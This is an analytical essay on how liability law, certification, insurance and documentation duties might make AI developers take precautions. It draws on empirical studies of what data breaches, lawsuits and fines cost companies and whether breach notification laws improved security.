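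Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide whether a company was careful, but they would still have to decide what caused the harm, which was the issue in the Roundup case. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, one reader replied to Ball more generally that if a careless developer doesn't pay for a bystander's injury, the bystander bears the loss, even though the developer could have prevented it far more easily. The reader would rather make lawsuits cheaper than get rid of them.

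#### Software without liability

Software companies have mostly avoided this system. They sell their products as is, and customers accept long contracts that disclaim the company's liability. Courts have also struggled to define reasonable care in writing software. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball credits this freedom with helping software drive American growth and warns that liability could end that. But Ball doubts the protection will last for AI and isn't sure it should.

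The software industry grew with little liability, but that is not evidence that liability fails to make products safer, because courts rarely imposed it on software companies. These companies' disclaimers also bind only the customers who accept them, so they would not bind a stranger whose savings someone else's AI agent steals.

#### Extreme risks

Ball complains that people debating AI liability fixate on poorly understood disasters, while ordinary businesses and their insurers want to know who pays for the mistakes AI makes today. A reader replied that small accidents also raise the question of who pays when a careless developer injures a bystander. The reader had some doubts about how well negligence law would handle extreme risks. Ball thinks liability does little about those risks because managers tend to put them out of mind.

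Ball has since raised the judgment-proof problem too, in a passage that Baker (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*. Ball argues that Anthropic, worth about $800 billion, would have "little incentive" to prevent a $5 trillion cyberattack. Baker replies that the incentive is too small but still substantial. Suppose the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and any loss above $400 billion would ruin the company. Preventing the attack is then worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. In Baker's model, where each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, the company would spend $13.3 million on prevention when it should spend $35.2 million.

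#### The evidence Ball cites

In the same comments, Ball says a "wide empirical literature" casts doubt on whether liability makes companies take precautions, but he names none of it. The *Framework* paper cites books by Peter Huber and Robert Kagan and an article by Richard Epstein as critiques of the American system, George Priest on the insurance crisis of the 1980s, and Victor Schwartz and colleagues on suing the richest defendant. Ball uses these works to show that lawsuits are expensive and unpredictable, not to measure whether accidents fell.

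Ball also cites a 2003 Congressional Budget Office report for the estimate that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in these lawsuits. That makes the lawsuits a poor way to compensate victims, but it doesn't weaken deterrence, because the company pays the full amount either way. Ball calls the evidence on safety mixed. When a reader on Hyperdimensional asked whether products had become safer, Ball replied, "I cannot prove a negative".

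Ball's own history suggests that liability changes behaviour a great deal. Towns removed diving boards, and doctors ordered unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. But these examples also suggest that people may respond to liability by giving up useful activities or protecting themselves legally, instead of making what they do safer.

### Too weak, or the wrong tool?

Supporters of liability can explain most disappointing results by saying that companies paid too little or too rarely. Weil, for example, proposed punitive damages because ordinary damages are too small for the largest risks. Supporters could explain away any failure like this unless they say in advance how large a sanction should be enough to improve safety.

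The obvious test is to compare companies that face larger sanctions with similar companies that face smaller ones and see whether the first group improves more. The increase in sanctions has to be large, because a precaution that must be bought all at once is worth buying only when the expected sanction is above a certain level. In the running example that level is 80% of the harm, so a study of a law that doubled the expected sanction from 15% to 30% would find no effect, even though a much larger increase would have worked. If companies still don't improve when the likely sanctions clearly exceed the cost of a known precaution, the sceptics have the better explanation.

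Researchers also need to look at what companies spend money on when sanctions rise. Larger sanctions might improve safety more if they lead to fewer weaknesses that an outsider can detect, but they could make things worse if they lead mainly to more legal work. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right about insurance, companies that pay for their own losses should improve more than those that pay a flat premium.

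Ball's claim about managers needs a separate test. A 10% chance of losing $10 million and a 0.01% chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected cost of $1 million. If companies that could afford either loss guard against the first and ignore the second, higher damages for catastrophes won't help much. Charging for near misses might still work, because it would replace a rare, enormous bill with smaller, more frequent ones.

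## The case for joining liability to rules, certification or insurance

A third group of proposals keeps liability but makes up for its weaknesses with measures such as safety rules, outside certification, compulsory insurance or a duty to record risks. The economic argument for combining them dates back to *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984). It named four things that decide whether society should control a risk by making people pay for accidents or by telling them in advance what to do: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

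### Shavell's four tests and an AI developer

An AI developer usually knows its own model better than any official does, which in most cases favours liability. But governments have secret information about weapons and foreign hackers, so an official might write the better rule for those risks. Even Ball, who distrusts central regulators, suggests that developers let the government test models for national security risks before release.

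A large developer can pay damages for a bad medical answer or a stolen bank balance but not for a catastrophe, which is a reason to use rules for the largest harms. A developer is most likely to escape a lawsuit when a criminal was using its model, whereas someone misled by a chatbot can at least show a court the conversation.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because lawsuits cost money only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. But each lawsuit is expensive. Ball cites an estimate that a federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half in ordinary injury suits. Very few companies build the most advanced models, so supervising those companies should also be fairly cheap.

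Shavell thought it broadly sensible that societies leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly restrict major hazards to health and the environment. The same division for AI would leave everyday mistakes to the courts and put the risk of disaster under safety rules. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, written at the Institute for Law & AI. They think the case for liability is especially strong for extreme risks because nobody yet knows which precautions to require. They add that courts are least likely to face many weak lawsuits when the harm is rare and obvious.

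Both arguments have force because the tests conflict for AI disasters. The developer couldn't pay for the damage, which favours a rule, but the regulator doesn't know what the rule should be, which favours liability.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better when each has such a defect. Suppose two developers look identical to a regulator. A basic precaution costs each developer $0.8 million a year and prevents $1 million of expected harm. A separate, stronger precaution costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm at the riskier developer, but only $0.5 million at the other.

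If each developer pays for half the harm it does, liability alone leads the riskier one to buy the stronger precaution, which cuts its liability by $1.5 million. Neither developer buys the basic precaution. A rule requiring both precautions would change that, but it would also make the safer developer spend $1 million on the stronger one to prevent $0.5 million of harm. Requiring only the basic precaution and leaving the stronger one to liability works best. Society then gains $2.4 million a year, compared with $2 million from liability alone and $1.9 million from a rule requiring both.

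Combining a rule with liability works only if a company that obeys the rule can still be held liable. Otherwise, a riskier developer would take only the basic precautions the rule requires.

### Certification in exchange for a safe harbour

Ball would give up some of that continuing liability to get developers to accept outside inspection. In his proposal, a government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer can choose one of these bodies, which then audits the developer every year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from injury lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

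A developer loses the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also doesn't cover claims under laws such as consumer protection, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and started defrauding people, the victims could still sue.

Ball singles out misuse because AI will underlie so much human activity that developers can't reasonably answer for all of it. He compares a developer to someone who sells water from a spring that gives apes human intelligence, and says the seller shouldn't be liable for everything anyone then does with it. He also points out that railways, telephone networks and other industries with this kind of protection are often heavily regulated. The comparison with those industries therefore supports replacing liability with oversight, not simply removing it.

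The safe harbour can be a strong incentive. In the earlier example, a $0.8 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose the accident would be a case of misuse. Under strict liability, a company that pays for half the harm saves only $0.5 million by buying the precaution, so it doesn't buy it. If a certifier makes the precaution a condition of the safe harbour, buying it removes the company's whole expected bill of $1 million, so the company buys it.

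A negligence rule would have the same effect if juries always recognised reasonable care. Certification therefore improves on current law only if certifiers judge care more accurately than juries, or at least more predictably. Certification also leaves the developer with little legal reason to do more than the certifier requires.

The incentive to get certified depends on how much the company would otherwise expect to pay in lawsuits. If it expected to pay for only 15% of the harm, immunity would be worth $0.3 million a year, and the company wouldn't spend $0.8 million to get it. A certificate might also help to win corporate customers, which Ball thinks could matter more to developers than an ordinary fine. Without that benefit, developers would decline a voluntary scheme that cost more than they expected to lose in court. Ball describes the choice between certification and ordinary liability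 as a kind of market test, but developers would pick the system that costs them less, which may not be the one that prevents more harm.

#### Weak certifiers

Developers would also be tempted to pick the most lenient certifier. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

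The threat to revoke a certifier's licence may not be very believable. If one body had certified most of the industry, a commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose careful companies to lawsuits along with the careless one. The rule would also have to specify whether revocation applies to harm already done. If it doesn't, the company that caused the disaster keeps its immunity for that disaster.

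Even an honest certifier may not know what to test. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Many of the people who could build such evaluations have worked for AI developers and may own shares in those companies. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell such shares, or limiting how many of the staff can come from the industry.

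#### Cheap immunity

Legislators may also grant immunity while requiring little in return. Under SB 3444, an Illinois bill, a developer would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To get this protection, it would only have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and that experts thought it too weak to pass. Anthropic backed a different bill, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for serious harm to children.

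Weil and Arnold warn that protecting companies in return for such light duties would be historically unusual. It would also remove much of the companies' reason to take any precaution that the law doesn't specify.

One weaker version of Ball's safe harbour would protect developers only when misuse causes less than, say, $500 million of property damage. Developers would still be liable for disasters, but those are the cases in which they are least able to pay. A developer with $10 billion would be immune for harms below $500 million and unable to pay in full for harms above $10 billion, so liability would work properly only between those amounts.

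Another version would have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. This may be a much smaller reward than it sounds, because a victim suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

An early version of California's SB 813 included such a presumption, but it was dropped before the bill became law in September 2026, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the law, the state will designate independent organisations to assess AI systems. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared a separate Californian system of standards.

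California therefore has a system for approving auditors but lacks Ball's main incentive for developers to hire them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois instead requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, under a law signed in July. This requirement applies however little a developer fears lawsuits, but the usefulness of the audits still depends on the quality of the auditors.

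### Compulsory or encouraged insurance

Insurance could help with companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a small developer has only $10 million and might cause the same $100 million accident. Under strict liability, the $0.8 million precaution saves the developer just $0.1 million a year, because it can't lose more than it has. If the law requires the developer to buy $100 million of cover, and the insurer charges according to risk, the precaution cuts the premium by $1 million and becomes worth taking.

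Encouraging companies to buy insurance is less likely to work than requiring it, because companies with few assets have little to protect and so have the least reason to buy it.

In 2025 a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI suggested that encouraging insurance might make companies pay for more of the harm they do to others. Weil and Arnold replied that it wouldn't do so without liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to buy insurance. Making insurance compulsory doesn't solve the problem, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect, not on the harm the company does.

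Compulsory insurance can make up for a company's lack of assets, but not for victims' inability to sue. In the running example, the expected harm is $2 million a year. If victims could recover only 15% of it, a fully insured company would pay a premium of about $0.3 million, and the precaution would save the company $0.15 million. A safe harbour that blocked those claims would reduce both figures to about zero.

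Insurance also works only up to the amount of cover that insurers will sell. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for a radiation accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims receive money quickly, but an accident can do far more damage than the cap covers, and operators have no financial reason to prevent the damage above it. The other main danger is that insurers charge careful and careless companies the same, as Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance.

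### Duties to document risks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they take account of national and international standards. These duties can make liability more effective by giving courts a standard of care and evidence of whether a company met it.

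Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST, can already have this effect. American courts often look to an industry's customs but don't have to accept them. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat without a working radio fell short of reasonable care, although tugboats commonly had none. A radio would have cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. If a court found from a developer's records that the developer knew of a danger and a cheap way to reduce it, the court could reason the same way, even if no competitor had taken the precaution.

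Better records can lead a company to take precautions even if courts still make many mistakes. In the earlier example of an uninsured company that victims always sue for negligence, the precaution saved $2 million a year if juries judged the company's care perfectly and $0.5 million if they guessed. A precaution costing $0.8 million a year becomes worth buying once juries are right 60% of the time.

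But the same records can help prove a company negligent, so requiring it to write down every danger it finds gives it a reason to look for fewer. The company can also produce a lot of paperwork without changing anything. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry complied formally while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They want developers to record how they weighed risks against other goals, and why, instead of just completing a checklist. That would give a court more to examine, though a company's lawyers could write those explanations too. A duty to run particular tests would be harder to evade, but a regulator would have to know which tests matter.

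Weil and Arnold support more transparency but don't expect it to be enough. They note that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, but that this alone did little to change the incentives of fossil fuel companies.

### The facts in dispute

Weil, the sceptics and those who would combine liability with other measures disagree partly about law and politics. But much of the disagreement is about how companies behave, and evidence could narrow it. Five questions matter most:

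1. Are the sanctions large enough for companies to notice? If they are tiny, past failures say little about whether Weil's much larger ones would work. A safe harbour from tiny sanctions would also be worth little to a developer.
2. Do companies respond with real precautions? They might instead hire lawyers, produce paperwork or withdraw useful products. All three positions need an answer, because certification and insurance can also reward the appearance of safety.
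3. Does liability work when somebody else misuses the product? Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which don't pay for their customers' frauds. Kierans and colleagues compare them to nuclear operators, who are liable for harm by outsiders if their own security was inadequate. The better comparison depends largely on how much misuse a developer can prevent at a reasonable cost.
4. Does the threat of paying drive problems into hiding? Courts, certifiers and insurers all need to know what went wrong, so a sanction that discourages companies from investigating or reporting could weaken every one of these designs.
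5. Does liability reach disasters? Weil hopes to reach them by charging for near misses, while Ball doubts that managers think about such remote losses at all. If Ball is right, rules that apply before release would have to do most of the work for the worst risks, even if liability works well for ordinary ones.

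## Whether breaches, lawsuits and fines cost companies enough to notice

Data security is a good field for testing the first of these questions because every American state now requires companies to tell people when their personal data leaks, so researchers know of thousands of breaches. They have used share prices, sales, court cases, fines and company accounts to estimate what breaches cost companies, and their estimates range from almost nothing to more than a billion dollars for a single breach.

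Whether a cost is big enough to matter depends on how much a company would have to spend to avoid it. Suppose the earlier $0.8 million precaution halves a 2% yearly risk of a breach. For a company worth $10 billion, it pays off only if a breach would cost more than $80 million, or 0.8% of the company's value. Some of the main share-price studies find losses above that figure, and others find losses below it.

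### Share prices

Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, found some of the clearest losses. They studied attacks from 2005 to 2017 in which outsiders broke into an American company's systems and took personal information. Over the three days around 165 announcements of such attacks, the companies' shares fell an average of 0.8% further than the market's movement implied. The average drop was 1.1% over both five and eleven days. The losses came mainly from the 118 attacks that exposed financial information, such as credit card or Social Security numbers. For those attacks, the average drop over five days was 1.5%, compared with almost nothing for the other 47.

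The damage may also have lasted. Compared with similar companies that had not been attacked, those that lost financial information had sales growth about 3 percentage points lower in the following years, and their credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch. The sales estimate is only just statistically significant, and none of the year-by-year estimates behind it is, so it is weaker evidence than the share prices.

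Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Shares in the breached companies they studied lost less than 0.3% on average around the announcement, and within days they were performing no differently from shares in similar companies. Later revenue, sales growth, profitability and audit fees didn't differ either. Only rare, catastrophic breaches did serious damage. Shares in Equifax, a credit-reporting company, dropped 18.4% after it disclosed in 2017 that a breach had affected more than 140 million people.

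In the example, a loss of 1.5% would cost the company $150 million, which makes the precaution well worth buying. A loss of 0.3% would cost $30 million, so the precaution would save only $0.3 million a year. If the shares recover within days, an investor who keeps them has lost nothing. Richardson, Smith and Watson quote a Sony security executive, Jason Spaltro, who reasoned this way: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss."

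### Why the share-price studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they count different incidents as breaches. Investors seem to care much more about stolen card numbers than about most other incidents, so a study that includes many mild cases will find a smaller average loss. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues used news reports from 2012 to 2022 and found that losses varied by type of incident and company. Data breaches cost companies 1.3% of their value and incidents at health companies cost 5.2%, but ransomware had no clear effect.

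Maréchal and colleagues found that shares fell by an average of 0.89% across all their incidents, a total of $277 billion, but they could not distinguish that average from zero after correcting for two statistical problems. The fall looks far too large to be chance by the usual method, which treats every incident as separate evidence. However, companies that suffer attacks tend to resemble each other, so their shares often move together for unrelated reasons. Shares also swing more than normal when there is news of any kind.

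The true average could still differ from zero. Suppose unrelated news typically moves a share by 4% over three days. Averaging 350 breaches would reduce this noise to about 0.2%, which is too much to distinguish a true loss of 0.3% from no loss. Studies of this size can detect a typical loss of 1%, but they can easily miss a smaller one that would still cost a large company tens of millions of dollars.

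Looking at a longer period doesn't solve the problem, because far more unrelated news can move a share price in a year than in three days. Some of the best evidence for a lasting effect comes from a study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, which found that breached companies' shares did 3.5% worse than expected over a year. Banks in that study also lost deposits, and other companies lost sales.

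Investors also can't react to a breach they never hear about. *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) describes research by Amir and others which found that shares fell significantly only when someone outside the company revealed the attack. According to an article in The Hill, companies tend to withhold the more damaging incidents. The published studies may therefore understate what a serious breach would cost if it became public, but a company that expects to keep a breach quiet has even less to fear than those studies suggest.

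Kamiya and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the lost share value came from damage to companies' reputations. They took 75 attacks with a combined loss of $104 billion and subtracted about $1.2 billion in recorded costs, such as investigations and legal penalties. That left 99% of the loss unexplained. They found that the unexplained part was larger for companies whose sales growth fell more, which is consistent with customers and investors having lost confidence.

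However, the 99% figure is much too high to rely on. The researchers had cost data for only 21 of the 75 attacks and in effect counted the costs of the rest as zero. For those 21 alone, the unexplained share was 93%. A bigger problem is that the share price fell after all 75 of the attacks they included. Share prices rise and fall all the time, so adding up only the falls would show a large loss even if breaches had no effect.

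### Whether customers leave

Notification laws are supposed to work partly by embarrassing companies in front of their customers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) looked for this effect at Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had broken into the company's payment systems. They had been collecting card details from its tills for months and, by the company's estimate, took 56 million card numbers.

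The researchers had every debit card purchase that one large bank processed at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks, nine of them before the news. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 stores that didn't, because simply comparing sales before and after the news would have picked up seasonal changes too. If angry customers were leaving, sales should have fallen further where it was easy to switch. The estimated difference was zero, and it stayed close to zero when the researchers changed the distance or looked separately at busy and quiet stores.

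This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The margin of error on sales runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The figures for store visits are more precise, but they still allow for a fall of almost 5%. Home Depot's revenue was about $83 billion, so losing even 1% of a year's sales would have cost it about $830 million. The comparison would also miss a fall that was the same in both groups, for example if customers everywhere put off buying a new kitchen.

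Home Depot's customers were also shopping for hardware, and people choosing a bank or an email provider, who have more reason to care about security, may react differently. Results vary even among retailers. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Janakiraman and others of a retailer that sold through several channels, only one of which had a breach. Affected customers spent less through that channel, although loyal customers cut back less. Some of those affected moved to the retailer's other channels, and the effect faded over time.

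Target, another large retailer, seems to have suffered much more. According to NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, its earnings before interest and taxes fell from $5.52 billion in the year before its 2013 breach to $3.94 billion in the year after. Costs directly related to the attack, including settlements, came to only $292 million. If the rest of the fall was due to lost customers, losing them cost Target several times as much as the direct costs did. But Target's profits could have fallen for other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those from the effect of the breach.

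### Lawsuits and the cost of a typical breach

Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied more than 230 federal lawsuits over data breaches. About half of the known cases between 2000 and 2011 ended in a settlement, according to Boasiako and Keefe (2021) in *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*. Companies settled 30% more often when the victims said they had lost money or when they sued together in a class action.

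Other victims have trouble getting a court to hear their case. Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a real injury, a requirement called standing. *When Is a Cyber Incident Likely to Be Litigated*, a later study of incidents and lawsuits, found that a lack of standing is common in these cases. Someone whose Social Security number is for sale online, but who hasn't lost any money, may not be able to sue. This lowers q, the chance that the company pays.

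Legal penalties varied widely across the 21 attacks for which Kamiya and colleagues had cost data. The average was $29 million, but the median was zero, so at least half of these companies had no recorded penalty and a few paid a great deal.

The total cost of an incident follows the same pattern. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) describes Romanosky's later study of about 12,000 incidents, in which a typical incident cost the company around $200,000, about as much as its yearly budget for information security. Most cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. eWEEK reports that retailers lose 1.3% of revenue to shrinkage, which includes theft, and that online fraud costs 0.9%. Those losses recur every year, while a company may go many years without a breach, so the real gap is wider still. Schneier's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is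 Less than You Might Think* (2016) concludes that underspending on security and paying for the breaches often makes business sense.

But a company should base its spending on the average cost of an incident, which takes rare disasters into account, rather than on the cost of a typical one. Maréchal and colleagues report that the average cost in Romanosky's data was $6 million, about 35 times the median of $170,000, because a few incidents were extremely expensive. A company with a one-in-ten chance of an incident each year should therefore expect to lose $600,000 a year, though using the median would give only $17,000.

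Those disasters can be very large. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020) put the median loss among extreme incidents at $47 million, and five of them cost at least $1 billion each. The largest loss relative to company size was nearly 100 times the company's annual revenue. If Ball is right that managers ignore unlikely disasters, they may still act on something closer to a typical loss.

Romanosky's estimate leaves out reputational damage, falls in share price and harm to other people. David Severski, who co-wrote the Cyentia report, told Cybersecurity Dive that the team had hoped to find hard data on reputational damage but found none in public sources. This lack of data is weak evidence that the damage was small. Lost customers are harder to count than legal fees, because a company rarely knows who would have come if there had been no breach.

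### How often regulators fine companies

*Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) compares penalties under several sets of security rules. In 2022, American regulators imposed 22 penalties under HIPAA, the main health privacy law, which covers an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations. That is fewer than 0.1 penalties per 10,000 organisations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led to 493 fines among 36.7 million companies, or about 0.13 per 10,000.

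At the American rate, the average organisation would face a penalty about once every 125,000 years. Even if every penalty were $16 million, the largest that federal regulators had ever collected under HIPAA, the expected cost would be about $130 a year. A big insurer with millions of patient records faces a higher risk than a small clinic, and any company faces a higher risk once it has had a breach. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of q for a large company, but they suggest that most small organisations have little reason to think about fines.

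Park and Hastings treat the rarity of penalties as a sign that most organisations obey the rules. But penalties would be just as rare if many organisations broke the rules and regulators seldom acted.

Card companies have their own security standard, PCI DSS, for any business that takes card payments. Industry sources put the penalties for breaking it at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, but there is no public count of how often businesses pay them. The bank that processes a shop's card payments is usually responsible for enforcing the standard, and it risks losing the shop's business if it is too strict. In 2022 only about a third of organisations complied fully.

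When companies are fined, the amount is usually small for their size. The health insurer Anthem paid the $16 million HIPAA penalty in 2018, after a breach in 2015. Its revenue that year was about $91 billion, so the penalty equaled about an hour and a half of revenue. With penalties under state law, the total was $48.2 million, or less than five hours of revenue.

The GDPR allows much larger fines, up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. Meta's record fine of €1.2 billion came to almost 1% of its annual revenue. However, it was for sending Europeans' data to the United States, not for a breach, so it is better evidence of how much regulators can fine a company than of what poor security costs.

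Regulators' fines in Kamiya and colleagues' data were smaller still. They totaled $2 million across the 21 attacks with recorded costs, compared with $613 million in legal penalties and $24 billion in lost share value. All of those attacks happened before the GDPR came into force in 2018. For most of the period researchers have studied, then, fines were too small for us to learn whether large ones would work.

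### What company accounts show

Share prices reflect only what investors expect. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements*, Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore (2026) looked at quarterly accounts instead. They matched the companies hit in 338 incidents between 2014 and 2025 with companies of similar size and profits in the same industries, then followed both groups from a year before each incident to a year after.

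Data breaches and ransomware had different effects. After a data breach, companies took on more debt and other liabilities and invested more. By the third quarter after the quarter when the news came out, their liabilities were about 13% higher than expected from the comparison, but their operating profit showed no lasting fall. After a ransomware attack, companies did not borrow more, but their operating profit fell in the third and fourth quarters. That fall is hard to express in dollars because the researchers had to rescale profits to include the many companies that were already making losses.

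The data breach result is hard to interpret. For a company with $2 billion in liabilities, a 13% increase is about $260 million. That is more than 40 times the average cost in Romanosky's study, so much of the money probably went on something other than cleaning up. Kamiya and colleagues found that attackers tend to hit more valuable and profitable companies, which might have been about to expand anyway. But the two groups' finances moved in parallel during the year before the attacks, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

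Boasiako and Keefe found instead that the companies they studied built up cash after a breach, raised less money from outside and cut back on investment. Those with the most severe breaches saved the most cash. The researchers think investors saw these companies as riskier, which made it harder to raise money. The two studies cover different periods and use different comparison groups, and neither establishes how a typical company pays for a breach. But both suggest that finance departments notice breaches, even if the share price soon recovers. That does not necessarily mean security improves as a result.

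Liability matters more for preventing data breaches than for preventing ransomware. Ransomware stops a company's own factories and offices, so the company has a strong reason to prevent it even if nobody can sue. In a data breach, criminals take information they can use to hurt other people while the company's business carries on, so the pressure to prevent it has to come mainly from customers, courts and regulators.

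### Who pays when the company doesn't

Competitors and business partners bear some of the cost of a breach. Haislip and colleagues studied 353 breaches between 2010 and 2018 and found little clear effect on the breached companies' shares. But shares in other companies in the same industry fell by an average of 0.13% over three days, a combined loss of roughly $148 million per breach across about 33 companies. Auditors also charged these competitors higher fees that year, and shares in insurers with large cyber businesses fell. According to CIO Dive, researchers at the American Enterprise Institute estimated that companies with economic links to a victim lose 44% as much as the victim.

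Some of this loss reflects risk that existed before the breach rather than damage the breach caused. When one retailer loses its customers' card numbers, investors may realise that other retailers are less secure than they had thought, and those retailers' share prices may fall. That might encourage them to improve their security, but it does not punish the retailer that had the breach.

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Richardson, Smith and Watson compared this estimate with their own results and concluded that the harm from breaches falls mostly on the wider economy and private citizens, not on the breached companies.

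Hydari and colleagues describe that harm as uneven, with a very large number of people harmed a little and a few harmed a lot. Suppose the theft of 56 million card numbers from Home Depot caused each card's owner $10 worth of trouble, such as checking statements and waiting for a new card. The total would be $560 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $10. A class action can combine such small losses, but only if the court accepts that time spent dealing with the bank counts as an injury.

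## Whether companies improved security when the sanctions grew

A company that faces a larger sanction may spend more on security, the money may buy useful safeguards, and the safeguards may prevent breaches. Any of these steps can fail. The company might spend the money on reports that nobody reads, and a better firewall won't stop an employee from losing a laptop. A study of budgets can therefore correctly find an effect even when a study of breaches correctly finds none.

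Most of the evidence comes from studies of breach notification laws. US states adopted these laws at different times between 2002 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that already had one with states that didn't.

These laws are a fairly weak test of liability, though, because they raise the cost of a breach mainly through letters to customers, credit monitoring and bad publicity. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, counted 16 states whose laws also let people sue the company themselves (a private right of action). But this right covers the company's failure to notify them properly, not the poor security that let the attackers in.

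### Server software after California's law

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, tracked the age of the web server software at 213,810 American companies from 2000 to 2018. The data came from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves web pages along with the software name and version that servers usually send with them. Age matters because updates close holes that attackers already know about. Companies have some reason to delay updates, since installing them takes staff time and can break parts of a website.

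The main estimate uses only about 15,000 of these companies' websites, between 2000 and 2005. They belonged to local businesses such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes, and ran on Apache, the most popular server software. California's law protects Californians wherever a company has its headquarters, so a national retailer in Ohio had to obey it. A nursing home in Ohio probably didn't, which makes it a better comparison for a nursing home in California. The law's timing also helps the comparison, because legislators passed the bill quickly after hackers broke into a state data centre that held the legislators' own details, rather than in response to a change in how companies ran their servers.

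After the law, Californian companies ran software about 10 days newer than they otherwise would have. The average age was 19 months, so the improvement was about 1.7%. About a tenth of sites hid their version number, and the most favorable assumption about those sites raises the improvement to 2.7%. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by 6.6% to 7.9%. Websites on Microsoft's server software showed no clear effect, but those servers revealed only major versions, so the data would have missed smaller updates.

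Improvements of this size would prevent very few breaches. In Murciano-Goroff's model of hacking incidents, a busy healthcare website in 2017 had about a 1% chance of a reported hack if its software was a month old, and 1.4% if it was a year old. If the newer software causes that difference, software 1.7% newer would reduce the odds of a hack by about 0.3% under this model. Even the improvement at larger companies would reduce them by less than 1.5%. Companies that updated their servers may have made other improvements, so the law's full effect could be larger. But no count of breaches is accurate enough to detect a change of 0.3%.

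The same data show a much clearer response to a serious security bug in Apache, which became news in July 2002. Many companies installed the latest version, and the average age of the software fell abruptly both inside and outside California. Companies evidently could update quickly when they knew about a particular hole and had a free way to close it, whereas the law only made a breach more expensive.

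### Identity theft

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) studied harm to the public instead, using identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, between 2002 and 2009. By the end of that period, 45 states had a breach notification law. The complaints don't depend on what companies choose to report, though a notification letter may lead someone to discover a theft and complain about it.

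Romanosky and colleagues estimated in one version of the paper that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 5.7%, and later studies cite a published figure of 6.1%. According to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an early version covering 2002 to 2007 put the reduction at 2%. The result evidently depends a good deal on the years included.

A law could also reduce identity theft without any company changing how it protects data, because people who learn that a company has lost their data can cancel a card or freeze their credit. Slow notification makes this explanation somewhat less convincing. In notification letters from four states in 2014, Bisogni and colleagues found an average of 102 days between the breach and the letter, which gave criminals over three months to use the data first. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from better security, but the complaints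 can't show how much.

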